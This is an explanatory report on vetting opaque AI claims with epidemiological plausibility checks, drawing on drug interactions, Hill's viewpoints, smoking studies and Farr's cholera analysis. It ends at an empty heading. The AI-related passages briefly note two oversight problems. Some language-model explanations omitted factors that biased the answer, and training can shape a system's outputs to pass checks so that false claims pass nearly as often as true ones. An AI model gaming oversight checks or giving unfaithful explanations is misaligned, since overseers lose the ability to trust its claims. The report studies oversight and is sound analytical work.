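# Can overseers vet opaque AI claims with plausibility checks instead of explanations?

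## What can an overseer do with an AI claim that comes without an explanation?

An AI system can give a correct answer that nobody can trace back to reasons. Machine-learning systems store patterns learned from examples as numerical weights, and a programmer who reads the weights learns very little about why the system gave a particular answer. An *opaque claim* is a conclusion whose derivation the recipient cannot follow or inspect. The *overseer* is whoever has to decide whether to accept it, such as a doctor, a regulator, a journal, or sometimes a weaker AI model.

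One proposal for overseers borrows from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer decades before biologists worked out how it does so at the molecular level. They asked whether different studies agreed, whether the claim fitted existing knowledge, whether heavier smokers fell ill more often, and whether there was a credible way for smoke to cause cancer. Such *plausibility checks* test how well a claim fits with other claims, data or knowledge, but they have no proven limit on how often a false claim passes.

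### Four options, and one pair of drugs

Suppose a hospital's AI system warns that two common drugs, the antibiotic ceftriaxone and the heartburn medicine lansoprazole, are dangerous together, and nobody can follow how it reached that conclusion. Columbia University Medical Center's *Dangerous Drug Interactions Uncovered with Data Science* (2016) describes how a real algorithm picked out this pair from a US government database of reported side effects, although neither drug alone carried a known risk to the heart. That algorithm was simple enough for its makers to describe, but an overseer of a more opaque system would have no such description.

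The overseer could ask the system for an explanation, but would have trouble checking it. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, compares this to judging a translation from German without knowing German, because the explanation puts a pattern inside the model into human words and the reader has no access to the original. Language models write fluent explanations on request, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point to earlier research in which such explanations left out factors that had biased the answer. An explanation can also make sense to its reader without matching the evidence it claims to rest on, and without being true, so *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) lists these as separate criteria.

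Another option is to verify the claim without relying on the system's own account. If a classifier labels a photograph as containing a cat, someone can look at the photograph. If it labels a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can show that it was wrong. The nearest equivalent for the drug pair would be a clinical trial. Dan Roden of Vanderbilt University Medical Center recommended a small one in an editorial published with the Columbia study.

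Some direct tests are also *bounded checks*, meaning the overseer knows the maximum probability that a false claim will pass, whatever the system does. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who receives a schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser tests one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. With 50 requirements, the check is weak because it may catch such a schedule only 2% of the time, but the organiser knows the chance is no lower than that.

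The overseer could also wait for outcomes. Robbins mentions move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which observers thought strange at best until the rest of the game vindicated it. The wait was longer for the drug pair. Seven years after the Columbia study, Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death*, reported on 31,152 patients in 13 Ontario hospitals who had received ceftriaxone with either lansoprazole or another drug in its class. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that lansoprazole was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher risk of dangerous heart rhythms or cardiac arrest, and a 7.4 point higher risk of dying in hospital, than the other drugs.

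Those figures support the claim, but even if every additional arrhythmia or arrest had been fatal, they would account for less than a quarter of the additional deaths. Hospital codes may have missed some arrhythmias. The deaths may also reflect a *confounder*, a third factor that produces an association between two things when neither causes the other. The lansoprazole patients were already sicker (9.3% had previously been in intensive care, compared with 1.9% of the others), and although the researchers balanced the groups on that and many other measures, they could balance only what the hospitals had recorded. Waiting therefore has two drawbacks here. In the meantime, 3,747 patients in the study received both drugs, and the outcomes still need interpreting.

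In *Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions*, Lorberbaum, Sampson and colleagues (2016) at Columbia mostly tested plausibility. They began with 1.8 million side-effect reports, then examined the QT interval in 1.6 million electrocardiograms from 380,000 patients. This interval is a part of the heart's electrical cycle that can lead to fatal rhythms when it runs too long. Patients taking both ceftriaxone and lansoprazole were 1.4 times more likely to have an interval above 500 milliseconds, after correction for heart rate. The team then applied the drugs to cells in the laboratory and found that the combination blocked the hERG channel, an electrical pathway that helps keep the rhythm normal. The reports had shown no sign of a problem with lansoprazole and cefuroxime, a related antibiotic, and that pair had no significant effect in the patient records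 or in the laboratory.

### An explanation is not a mechanism

The question "why are these drugs dangerous together?" has two kinds of answer, which are easy to confuse. One is that the side effects reported for the pair resembled those of drugs already known to lengthen the QT interval. This is an *explanation* of how the algorithm reached its output. The other is that the two drugs jointly block the hERG channel, which is a *mechanism* that would make the claim true.

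An overseer can have an explanation without a demonstrated mechanism, or the reverse. The Columbia team had only an explanation before the laboratory work. If an inscrutable neural network had flagged the same pair, the same work would have supplied the mechanism without making the network any easier to understand. Mechanisms also vary in detail. The blocked channel is a credible route to harm, but Bai and colleagues note that the exact molecular mechanism remains unclear.

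The epidemiological proposal tends to blur this distinction. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) wants institutions to find risky AI outputs by recording many interactions between experts and AI systems in a standard form and looking for patterns, without access to the models' internals. The precedent is smoking, where public health action went ahead before the molecular mechanism was known. But Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll, who studied smokers in the 1950s, laid out their reasoning, so any reader could check their comparisons and object to them. An opaque AI claim comes without such reasoning, even though the biology may be well known.

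The smoking precedent shows that people can reasonably accept a claim without a mechanism, but not that they can accept one without knowing how the claimant arrived at it. This gap matters less when the overseer gathers the evidence independently, as the Columbia team did with its electrocardiograms, because the overseer can then judge the claim without relying on its origin. It matters a great deal when the supporting evidence comes from the same system as the claim. Tempest-Walters calls the link to epidemiology an analogy and says its main weakness is that one AI model would be scoring the outputs of another.

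### The four checks and the two errors

The checks in this report descend from a longer list of viewpoints that Hill published in 1965.

- *Consistency* is agreement between repeated or related results: across studies in epidemiology, across a system's answers in AI.
- *Coherence* is the absence of serious conflict between the claim and what people already know.
- *Dose-response* means that the effect grows steadily as the supposed cause grows, so that higher doses of the two drugs should lengthen the QT interval further.
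- The *mechanism* check asks for a credible account of how the world would make the claim true, such as the blocked channel.

Tempest-Walters describes a hypothetical mortgage case that comes close to a coherence check. In it, an AI system recommends rejecting an applicant because of a short employment history. Research shows that short employment predicts default only weakly once income stability is taken into account, so the recommendation gets a low score for evidence and goes to a human reviewer.

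Any such check can accept a false claim (*false acceptance*) or reject a true one (*false rejection*). For the drug pair, false acceptance means doctors needlessly switch patients to another heartburn medicine, and false rejection means some patients suffer arrhythmias that a switch would have prevented.

How sure the overseer needs to be depends on how bad each of these errors would be. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as switching needlessly, it makes sense to switch once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. This may be partly why careful people can give different advice about the same pair. In 2016, Roden thought the findings were not conclusive enough for doctors to tell patients to avoid it. In 2023, with more data, Bai and colleagues recommended avoiding it and stressed that safer alternatives exist. If the AI system had instead claimed that the pair was *safe*, wrongly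 accepting the claim would be the worse error, and a 10% probability that the claim was true would be far too low to act on.

### How much a pass is worth

A claim that passes a check deserves more belief than before, and the *likelihood ratio* measures how much more. It is the share of true claims that pass divided by the share of false claims that pass. Suppose true claims pass 90% of the time and false ones 30%. The ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. To use it, the overseer takes the odds that the claim is true before the check and multiplies them by the ratio:

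odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

A claim with a 50% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 1. Passing the check raises the odds to 3 to 1, a 75% chance. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%.

| Stage | True claims remaining | False claims remaining | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After one pass | 90 | 30 | 75% |
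| After a second, independent pass | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| After a second pass that merely repeats the first | 90 | 30 | 75% |

In the last row, the second check passes exactly the claims that the first one passed, so it adds no evidence, even though two passes may look reassuring. Real checks usually fall between the last two rows. If false claims that survived the first check pass the second 60% of the time instead of 30%, while true ones still pass 90% of the time, the second ratio is only 1.5 and belief rises to about 82%.

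Lorberbaum described the Columbia result as resting on "three independent lines of evidence". The cell experiment does seem independent of the other two, since a patient's illness has no effect on cells in a dish. The side-effect reports and the electrocardiograms are less clearly independent of each other. If very ill patients tend to receive both drugs and also tend to have disturbed heart rhythms, the same confounder could produce a signal in both. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) proposes a procedure that accounts for this kind of overlap when checking medical "digital twins", computer models that predict how a particular patient would respond to treatment. Evaluators compare a prediction with observed data, simulation and clinical knowledge, record where those share a source, and return a pass, a fail or an "indeterminate". Strong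 evidence of one kind cannot make up for a failure in another.

Additional checks also reject more true claims. In the table, 10 of the 100 true claims fail the first check, and 19 fail at least one of the two independent checks. Zhang and colleagues find the same trade-off in their protocol, where each further check guards against false claims but gives a true one another chance to fail.

The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. An algorithm that searches through huge numbers of drug pairs will flag many by chance. If only 1% of the flagged pairs are dangerous, passing one check with a ratio of 3 raises belief to about 3%, passing two independent checks raises it to about 8%, and it takes five to get past 50%. The Columbia team narrowed hundreds of suspect pairs to several dozen with a signal in the electrocardiograms, and then to the four with the largest effects, before anyone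 tested a pair in the laboratory.

All of this assumes that the overseer knows the 90% and the 30%. For most plausibility checks, nobody has measured either figure, and the 30% is harder to estimate. It can also rise if training has shaped a system's outputs to pass the check. False claims may then pass nearly as often as true ones, and the ratio falls towards 1.

### Results that people have accepted without following them

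The starkest examples of AI claims without explanations now come from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument. It came without a paper in ordinary language. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the unreleased paper at 60,000 pages. Alpöge has admitted that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke.

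One day after the release, the people who develop Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that the code proves the right statement and ran it through several independent proof checkers. Two of these checkers are mathematically guaranteed, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. The developers had not followed the proof's ideas, and said they looked forward to work that would explain them. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of the independent checkers processed the whole export in about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool made by Anthropic itself, but dozens of other people also compiled the library and got the same proof file.

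This is direct verification and depends very little on plausibility. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics and gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a concern closer to the overseer's problem in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. That description seems right. The trust has moved from the AI system to the checkers, which are much smaller and which other people can examine.

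Other AI results give an overseer less to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read claims of this kind, only about 45% came with any Lean code. Three of the papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. Even where there is code, readers must confirm that it proves the theorem in the paper, and as of mid-November nobody had done so systematically for OpenAI's collection. Someone must either work through the roughly 400 papers without code by hand or judge them by how plausible they look. The claim that two drugs are dangerous together is in the same position, since no proof checker can settle it and the hospital has to prescribe something in the meantime.

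## How do epidemiologists judge a cause before they know the mechanism?

In January 1965 Hill lectured to doctors who specialised in work-related illness. They often saw one group of workers fall ill more than others, without knowing why. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) discussed what to consider before concluding that an association like this, too clear to put down to chance, was causal. He thought the decisive question for preventive medicine was whether changing the exposure would change how often people fell ill, and he left the philosophy of causation alone. Finding out how the exposure caused harm might take a lot of research, and doctors did not always have to wait for it.

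An association can have four explanations other than causation: chance; bias, meaning a flaw in how researchers chose, questioned or followed people; a confounder; or reverse causation, in which the early stages of the disease lead to the exposure. Hill offered nine "viewpoints" for weighing causation against explanations like these. The last column of this table sorts the viewpoints by the explanation they help test. Hill did not sort them this way, but his examples mostly fit.

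| Viewpoint | What to look for | Rivals it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | A much higher rate of disease in exposed people | Chance, modest bias, weak confounders |
| Consistency | The same association in different places and by different methods | Chance, and bias peculiar to one kind of study |
| Specificity | A link with one disease and not with others | Bias or confounding that would raise many diseases at once |
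| Temporality | Exposure before disease | Reverse causation |
| Biological gradient | More disease with more exposure | Confounders that do not rise with the dose |
| Plausibility | A credible biological route | None directly |
| Coherence | No serious conflict with known facts about the disease | Bias within the studies, if the facts come from elsewhere |
| Experiment | Less disease once someone removes the exposure | Reverse causation, and confounders that stay the same |
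| Analogy | A similar cause with a similar effect | None directly |

Hill calls dose-response "biological gradient." His "plausibility" corresponds to the mechanism check, so it is narrower than plausibility checks in general. A credible biological route, or a similar case, raises an investigator's starting probability that the link is causal, but it does not directly rule out rival explanations because it does not test the data.

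### Could a hidden factor explain lung cancer in smokers?

*Proof of Causality* (Doll, 2002) describes how Doll and Hill dealt with rival explanations in their first smoking study. In 1948 and 1949 they compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 other patients of the same sex and similar age. Among men who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, the ratio of cancer patients to other patients was 27 times the ratio among lifelong non-smokers, which chance could hardly explain. Bias was a more serious worry, since people who believed they had lung cancer might have remembered smoking more, and interviewers might have pressed them harder. But some patients suspected of having lung cancer turned out not to have it. The same biases should have distorted their answers, yet their reported smoking habits resembled those of the other patients without the disease.

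The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher raised the two remaining rival explanations. He first suggested that early cancer might irritate the airways and that people might smoke to relieve the irritation. This reverse causation was not very persuasive, because most patients had started smoking in their teens, some 40 years before they fell ill. He also suggested a confounder, a genetic factor that made people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to lung cancer. He supported this second explanation by showing that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than non-identical twins.

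Some arithmetic shows how much such a factor would have to do. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have it, p₀ the share of non-smokers who have it, and r the number of times it multiplies the risk of lung cancer. If smoking itself does nothing, the death rate in smokers divided by the death rate in non-smokers is

[1 + p₁(r − 1)] / [1 + p₀(r − 1)]

This ratio never exceeds p₁/p₀ or r. In the figures Hill gave for British doctors, the heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at 32 times the rate of non-smokers. To produce that difference on its own, the hidden factor would have to be at least 32 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers and multiply the risk at least 32 times. It would be impossible for even 5% of non-smokers to have it, because then at least 160% of heavy smokers would need to have it.

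The last column below works through one case, in which the factor multiplies the risk by 100 and 2% of non-smokers have it.

| Cigarettes a day | Yearly lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors | Ratio to non-smokers | Share who would need the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 | 2% |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 8 | 23% |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 20 | 59% |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 | 95% |

So the factor would have to track how much people smoke as well as whether they smoke. Hill thought anything so closely tied to smoking should be easy to detect, and he felt entitled to reject critics who say only that such a factor may exist and name no candidate. *Smoking and lung cancer* (Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, 1959) had already used this argument against Fisher. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) gives the general condition that a confounder can fully explain an association only if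 its links with both the exposure and the disease are at least as strong as the association itself, measured as a ratio of risks.

The argument is much weaker for coronary thrombosis. Smokers died of it at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers, so a confounder might need to be only twice as common among smokers, as lack of exercise or a poor diet could be. Hill still thought there was good evidence that smoking was a cause, but he found other explanations easier to imagine here. For the same reason, he preferred ratios to differences when judging causes. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, only 71 in every 10,000 houses supplied with polluted water had a death, but the figure for houses with clean water was 5, so a confounder would have had to account for a 14-fold ratio.

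None of this fully rules out confounding, and Fisher suggested a genetic confounder. Doll says researchers took several more years to exclude that explanation, using changes in whole populations after some people gave up smoking and studies of identical twins with different smoking habits. He also thought it had always been hard to see how a genetic factor could explain the rise in lung cancer.

### When does a dose-response pattern help?

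The doctors' death rates rose almost in proportion to the number of cigarettes they smoked. If the two middle groups averaged 7.5 and 19.5 cigarettes a day, each daily cigarette was associated with about 0.07 extra deaths per 1,000 in both groups. The heaviest smokers fit the same line if they averaged about 33. Hill thought this pattern added a great deal to the evidence that smokers died more often. If light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, a causal explanation would have had to be much more complicated.

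A confounder can produce a gradient too. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of Down syndrome, which becomes steadily more common from first-born children to later-born ones. Birth order itself has no effect, but mothers are older at each successive birth, and the risk rises with the mother's age. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, conclude for this reason that a dose-response gradient may add less evidence than people commonly assume. That seems right as a general rule, but it does little to weaken the case that smoking causes disease. The mother's age is an obvious confounder once one looks for it, and nobody had found a comparable one for cigarettes.

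A gradient is more informative if the rival explanation predicts a different one. Women who took replacement oestrogen had higher rates of endometrial cancer, which affects the lining of the womb. Horwitz and Feinstein suggested that oestrogen merely caused bleeding, which sent women to doctors, who then found cancers earlier. Since the bleeding tends to start soon after treatment begins, this account predicted the greatest risk in women who had taken oestrogen only briefly. If oestrogen caused the cancer, the risk should have risen with longer use. According to Rothman and Greenland, the association was equally strong in short-term and long-term users, so earlier detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases. Since the association did not rise with longer use either, the result did more to eliminate the rival explanation than to confirm that oestrogen caused the cancer.

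The absence of a gradient can also mislead. Some exposures have a threshold, and if everyone in a study is above it, a higher dose makes no further difference.

### Agreement between studies that could go wrong in different ways

By 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General had found the link between smoking and lung cancer in 29 retrospective and 7 prospective studies. Retrospective studies start with patients and look back at their habits. Prospective studies record habits first and then track who falls ill, so the illness cannot distort people's memories of how much they smoked. Hill inferred from the agreement among all 36 studies that they did not share a constant error.

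Hill gave much more weight to similar results from quite different methods than to exact repetitions of one study. Suppose researchers want to know whether domestic crises bring on perforated ulcers, and they compare ulcer patients with patients in hospital for a hernia operation. A man whose wife has just left him still has to go to hospital at once with a perforated ulcer, but he may put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients will then report more crises even if crises have no effect on ulcers. Every exact repetition of the study would reproduce this error. Hill also warned that a different result from a different kind of inquiry does not refute the first one.

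Joseph Berkson, a critic of the smoking research, argued that the way participants were selected for prospective studies could make the smokers in them look less healthy than smokers in general. According to Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, Cornfield and his colleagues replied that such a distortion should fade over time, with the death rates of smokers and non-smokers in the study moving closer together. Instead, the association was stronger in the later part of the study than in the early part. Zwahlen regards this reasoning as an informal use of likelihood ratios.

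### How much should biology count?

Hill insisted that investigators cannot demand a plausible mechanism, because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. A nineteenth-century essayist thought it would be absurd for a passenger on an emigrant ship to blame his typhus on the vermin there. The passenger would have been right, since body lice carry typhus. Similarly, nothing known to eighteenth-century biologists supported or contradicted Percivall Pott's observation that chimney sweeps were unusually prone to scrotal cancer.

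Doll and Hill were in much the same position in 1950. Doll recalls that arsenic was the only carcinogen that British scientists then accepted as present in tobacco smoke, and that the evidence linking arsenic to lung cancer was only suggestive. Doll and Hill did not mention the lack of evidence that tobacco tar caused cancer in laboratory animals, because they found the human evidence so compelling.

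Hill also considered mechanisms. He designed the first randomised trial of a drug, which gave streptomycin to patients with tuberculosis. The results were positive, but *a systematic review+ (SR+) to combine associative and mechanistic evidence*, a 2025 study protocol on face masks, reports that he did not think they established that the treatment was effective, because bacteria can develop resistance to the drug. Knowing a mechanism can therefore weaken a claim that the outcome data support, as well as strengthen one.

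Coherence is a weaker requirement than plausibility, because a causal claim only has to avoid conflict with what is already known. The Surgeon General's committee found the claim that smoking causes lung cancer coherent with the rise in the disease over the previous generation and with the difference in death rates between men and women. Hill added two laboratory findings, changes in the lining of smokers' airways and substances in smoke that caused skin cancer in animals. He thought such findings helped greatly, but that their absence could not cancel the evidence from people. Arsenic, for example, causes skin cancer in humans, though at that time nobody had shown the same effect in any other animal.

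Evidence that seems to conflict with a causal claim needs checking as well. Fisher raised two such conflicts with the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Lung cancer was rising faster in men than in women, although he thought smoking had increased much more among women. And in the first study, fewer lung cancer patients than other patients said that they inhaled (62% against 67%), when one would expect more if smoke caused the disease. Doll replies that the first conflict disappears once one allows for the decades between smoking and cancer and compares people at the same ages. On inhaling, fuller data showed a lower risk of cancer in the large airways but a higher risk deeper in the lung. This may be because inhaling carries the smoke further in, but that explanation came after the awkward result, and Doll says only that it could make biological sense. His reply on timing is more convincing,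 because any slow-acting cause would need the same allowance. Still, the inhaling data show why a single conflict with expectations may not be enough to reject a claim.

### What happens when someone removes the cause?

Hill used "experiment" mainly to mean removing the suspected cause. For example, employers reduce the dust in a workshop, or people stop smoking, and investigators see whether the disease becomes less common. He thought this could give the strongest support for a causal claim. It bears directly on his practical question, and if an unrelated confounder were causing the disease instead, the disease should stay as common as before.

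The timing still needs checking, as an epidemic in Spain showed. In 1981 about 20,000 people there developed fever, cough and breathing trouble, and roughly 2% of them died. Investigators suspected cheap oil that street traders sold as olive oil. Some of it was rapeseed oil imported for industrial use, which contained a chemical called aniline. Across a dozen studies, 94% of affected families had bought such oil, compared with 40% of unaffected families. The government warned the public on June 10 and later exchanged suspect oil for pure olive oil. The epidemic declined, which looked like strong evidence that the oil was the cause, but investigators then noticed that the decline had begun at least a week before the warning.

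When the World Health Organization and the Spanish health ministry asked Doll for an independent opinion, he at first declined to say the oil was definitely the cause. The association was strong, but nobody had found a clear dose-response pattern, and no substance in the oil had produced the disease in animals. Better data arrived over the next 20 months. Researchers measured a by-product of aniline in oil from 93 households. Thirteen of the 16 samples with the most by-product came from affected families, compared with 11 of the 59 samples with none. A review of cases outside the epidemic area also found only two confirmed cases with no known link to the suspect oil. Doll then concluded that the oil was the cause, based more on the dose-response pattern than on the apparent experiment, and a court agreed.

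Rothman and Greenland point out that an experiment can also come out as predicted when the supposed mechanism is wrong. Someone who thinks swamp gas causes malaria can drain some swamps, leave others alone, and find that malaria falls where the swamps are gone, even though mosquitoes carry the disease. The result is still valuable by Hill's practical standard, because draining swamps does prevent malaria. The mistake would matter if officials relied on the supposed mechanism and tried to disperse the gas instead.

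### The nickel refiners

Hill thought nobody would hesitate to infer a cause in the case of about 1,000 workers and pensioners at a nickel refinery in South Wales, even with no known agent and no parallel study. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national death rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. Deaths from other cancers were about as expected, and 67 people died from all other causes, slightly fewer than the expected 72.

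All of the excess was among men who worked in the chemical processes, which helps rule out explanations that would apply to the whole workforce, such as living in the same district. The workers' death rate from other causes was normal, so a general problem with their health or with the records is also unlikely.

The refinery also provided an accidental experiment, because it had made changes in 1923, before anyone recognised a special hazard. Among men who started work there after that year, none had developed nasal cancer and there was no excess of lung cancer. Doll found 48 further deaths from lung cancer between 1948 and 1956, against 10 expected, and 13 from nasal cancer, against 0.1 expected.

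Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and no animal experiment had supported the link until shortly before Hill spoke. He still accepted the figures as proof of a grave industrial hazard. He relied on the strength and specificity of the association and on the effect of the 1923 changes, without a mechanism and with little help from consistency in the usual sense. Few associations are this extreme, so the case is a poor guide to what weaker evidence can support.

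### How sure does anyone need to be?

Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints can settle whether an exposure causes a disease, and that none is indispensable. He made no exception for temporality, but Doll does, because an exposure that comes after the disease cannot have caused it. Rothman and Greenland observe that this rules out the exposure only in the cases where it came after the disease, and that it may still cause the disease in other people.

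Statistical tests could not establish whether an association was causal either. Hill valued them as a guard against chance but thought they drew attention away from worse problems, such as losing track of 20% of the patients in a survey. A larger sample makes a chance result less likely but does not remove bias.

He also thought that how much evidence people need depends on what they intend to do. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence and replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, or fuels and foods they like. The 10% threshold for the drug pair is based on this principle. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* (Phillips and Goodman, 2004) describes the principle as perhaps his most important lesson, but criticises the morning-sickness example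 because he dismissed the women's own preferences and assumed without evidence that they would come to no great harm if they didn't have the drug.

### What modern methods have changed

Epidemiologists now often define a causal effect by comparing what happened to a person who had an exposure with what would have happened to the same person without it. Nobody can observe both of these *potential outcomes*, so researchers compare exposed and unexposed groups instead. The comparison works if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that the unexposed group would have had the same risk as the exposed group if it had also been exposed.

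Causal diagrams help researchers see what could spoil that comparison. They show variables as points, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Shimonovich and colleagues use a simplified example in which alcohol may increase the risk of active tuberculosis. Overcrowded housing has an arrow to drinking and another to tuberculosis, so drinking and tuberculosis would be correlated even if alcohol had no effect on the disease. If the diagram is correct, researchers should adjust for overcrowding.

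It also suggests a better version of specificity. One-to-one links are rare because most exposures have several effects and most diseases have several causes. Researchers can instead pick an outcome that the confounder could cause but the exposure could not plausibly cause, such as head lice in the tuberculosis example. If drinkers still have more head lice after the adjustment for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the result for tuberculosis is suspect too. The Columbia team's comparison with cefuroxime served a similar purpose for the drug pair.

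GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, gives some of the viewpoints explicit weights. Randomised trials start with a rating of "high" and other studies with "low". Reviewers can raise a low rating by one step for a large effect or two for a very large one, and by one more for a dose-response gradient. They lower ratings for problems such as bias or imprecision. The smoking studies could therefore move from "low" to "high" without a trial, if reviewers found no reason to lower the rating. Reviewers don't raise the rating when studies agree, because the studies may all share a bias, but they lower it for unexplained disagreement.

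Shimonovich and colleagues compared Hill's list with these approaches and found that strength, temporality, plausibility and experiment held up best. They found little clear use for analogy or coherence, partly because coherence is hard to tell apart from plausibility. The diagrams strengthen plausibility because researchers have to draw the supposed causal chain, which lets others criticise it.

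### The case against checklists

Hill's viewpoints soon became known as "criteria", a word he did not use for them. Phillips and Goodman object that people who treat them as a checklist have no method for deciding whether each item is met, or for combining the items into a conclusion. Rothman and Greenland argue that most of the items establish less than they seem to. A strong association rules out only a weak confounder or a modest bias, and consistency rules out only factors that vary between the studies. The strength of a cause's effect also depends on what other causes are present. In their hypothetical example, smoking adds 3 cases of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people each year among non-drinkers and 9 among drinkers, because smoking and drinking act together. Rothman and Greenland would rather have researchers measure the size of an effect and quantify every source of error, including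 bias and confounding.

People can also misuse Hill's list in the opposite way, by treating an unmet viewpoint as evidence of safety. Kundi (2006), in *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence*, quotes a published analysis that used the list to "confirm" that diesel exhaust does not cause multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. He replies that the list could show this only if exposure began after the disease did. Otherwise, an unmet viewpoint may just mean that nobody has done the relevant study.

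These objections are hard to answer if someone simply counts how many viewpoints a claim satisfies, but they have less force against what Hill and Cornfield did with smoking. Hill and Cornfield named a rival explanation, worked out what it would predict, and checked whether the evidence matched. Rothman and Greenland themselves describe a middle course that turns the criteria into tests between competing hypotheses. Ward (2009), in *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences*, is more pessimistic. He says the viewpoints support only very weak inferences, although he considers them useful for first assessing which associations deserve more rigorous study.

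Researchers still use the list. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (2026) applies all nine viewpoints alongside causal diagrams, GRADE and a calculation of how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be. The list's popularity was never based on measured success. In 2004, almost 40 years after the lecture, Phillips and Goodman knew of no study that had tested whether using such criteria made causal conclusions more likely to prove correct.

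## Where have these checks misled medicine, and how often?

False claims have passed these checks in medicine, sometimes all four at once, and true claims have failed them. Historians and epidemiologists have documented individual cases well, but a failure rate is much harder to find, because someone must first determine, without using the checks, which claims were true.

### Cholera and the height of the ground

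William Farr was in charge of statistics at the General Register Office, which compiled England's death records. Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, describes how Farr analysed the epidemic of 1848–49. Farr grouped London's districts by their average height above the high-water mark of the Thames, and found that the death rate fell steadily as the ground rose. He also found a formula for it. If C and C′ are the cholera deaths per 10,000 people in two districts, and e and e′ are their heights in feet, then

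C = C′ × (e′ + 12.8) / (e + 12.8)

In other words, the death rate multiplied by the height plus 12.8 comes to about the same number everywhere.

| Height above high water (feet) | Deaths per 10,000 from Farr's formula | Deaths per 10,000 observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

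Farr's claim that low ground bred cholera through the air also did well on the other checks. Most doctors at the time thought that epidemic diseases came from miasma, particles that rotting matter gave off. The filthy banks of a tidal river would produce a lot of it, and it would thin out with height, so the claim had a credible mechanism and fit what doctors believed. The result also held up in Liverpool, where William Duncan, the medical officer of health, grouped the city's districts by height and reported that they followed the same law.

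In fact, people caught cholera mainly by drinking water contaminated with sewage. Height was correlated with water quality in London because some of the lowest districts took their water from furthest down the Thames, where it was dirtiest. Farr noted that the areas with the most deaths were both the lowest and the furthest downstream, but he regarded sewage in the river as one more source of bad air. He used the Royal Observatory's estimates of evaporation from the Thames to support this idea. Because his theory could also explain the evidence for contaminated water as the cause, that evidence did not change his mind.

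Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004), in *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, reanalysed Farr's figures for 38 districts with logistic regression, which estimates the separate contribution of each of several factors. Of the eight factors in his data, height, water supply and the poor rate (a local tax that paid for relief of the poor) each had an independent effect. Judged by the size of the effects, water supply most deserved further investigation. Bingham and colleagues think this result would have changed Farr's conclusion. That seems optimistic, since height still had an independent effect and Farr already had an explanation for why dirty water should matter. Regression could have given him reason to study the water more closely, but it could not have shown whether people were drinking the poison or breathing it.

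An outbreak in 1866 persuaded Farr, because it separated the effect of water from that of height. The death rate was extremely high only in the part of London that the East London Waterworks Company supplied, especially among people whose water came from a reservoir at Old Ford. Investigators found that the company had been pumping from this reservoir illegally and that sewage had got into it. Farr concluded that water determined the character of the outbreak and that air made little difference, but he kept a modified version of his elevation law in his reports. He never accepted Snow's view that the law was a "remarkable coincidence". He was right that the pattern was too regular to be chance, but this did not show that height or air was the cause.

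### Hormones and the heart

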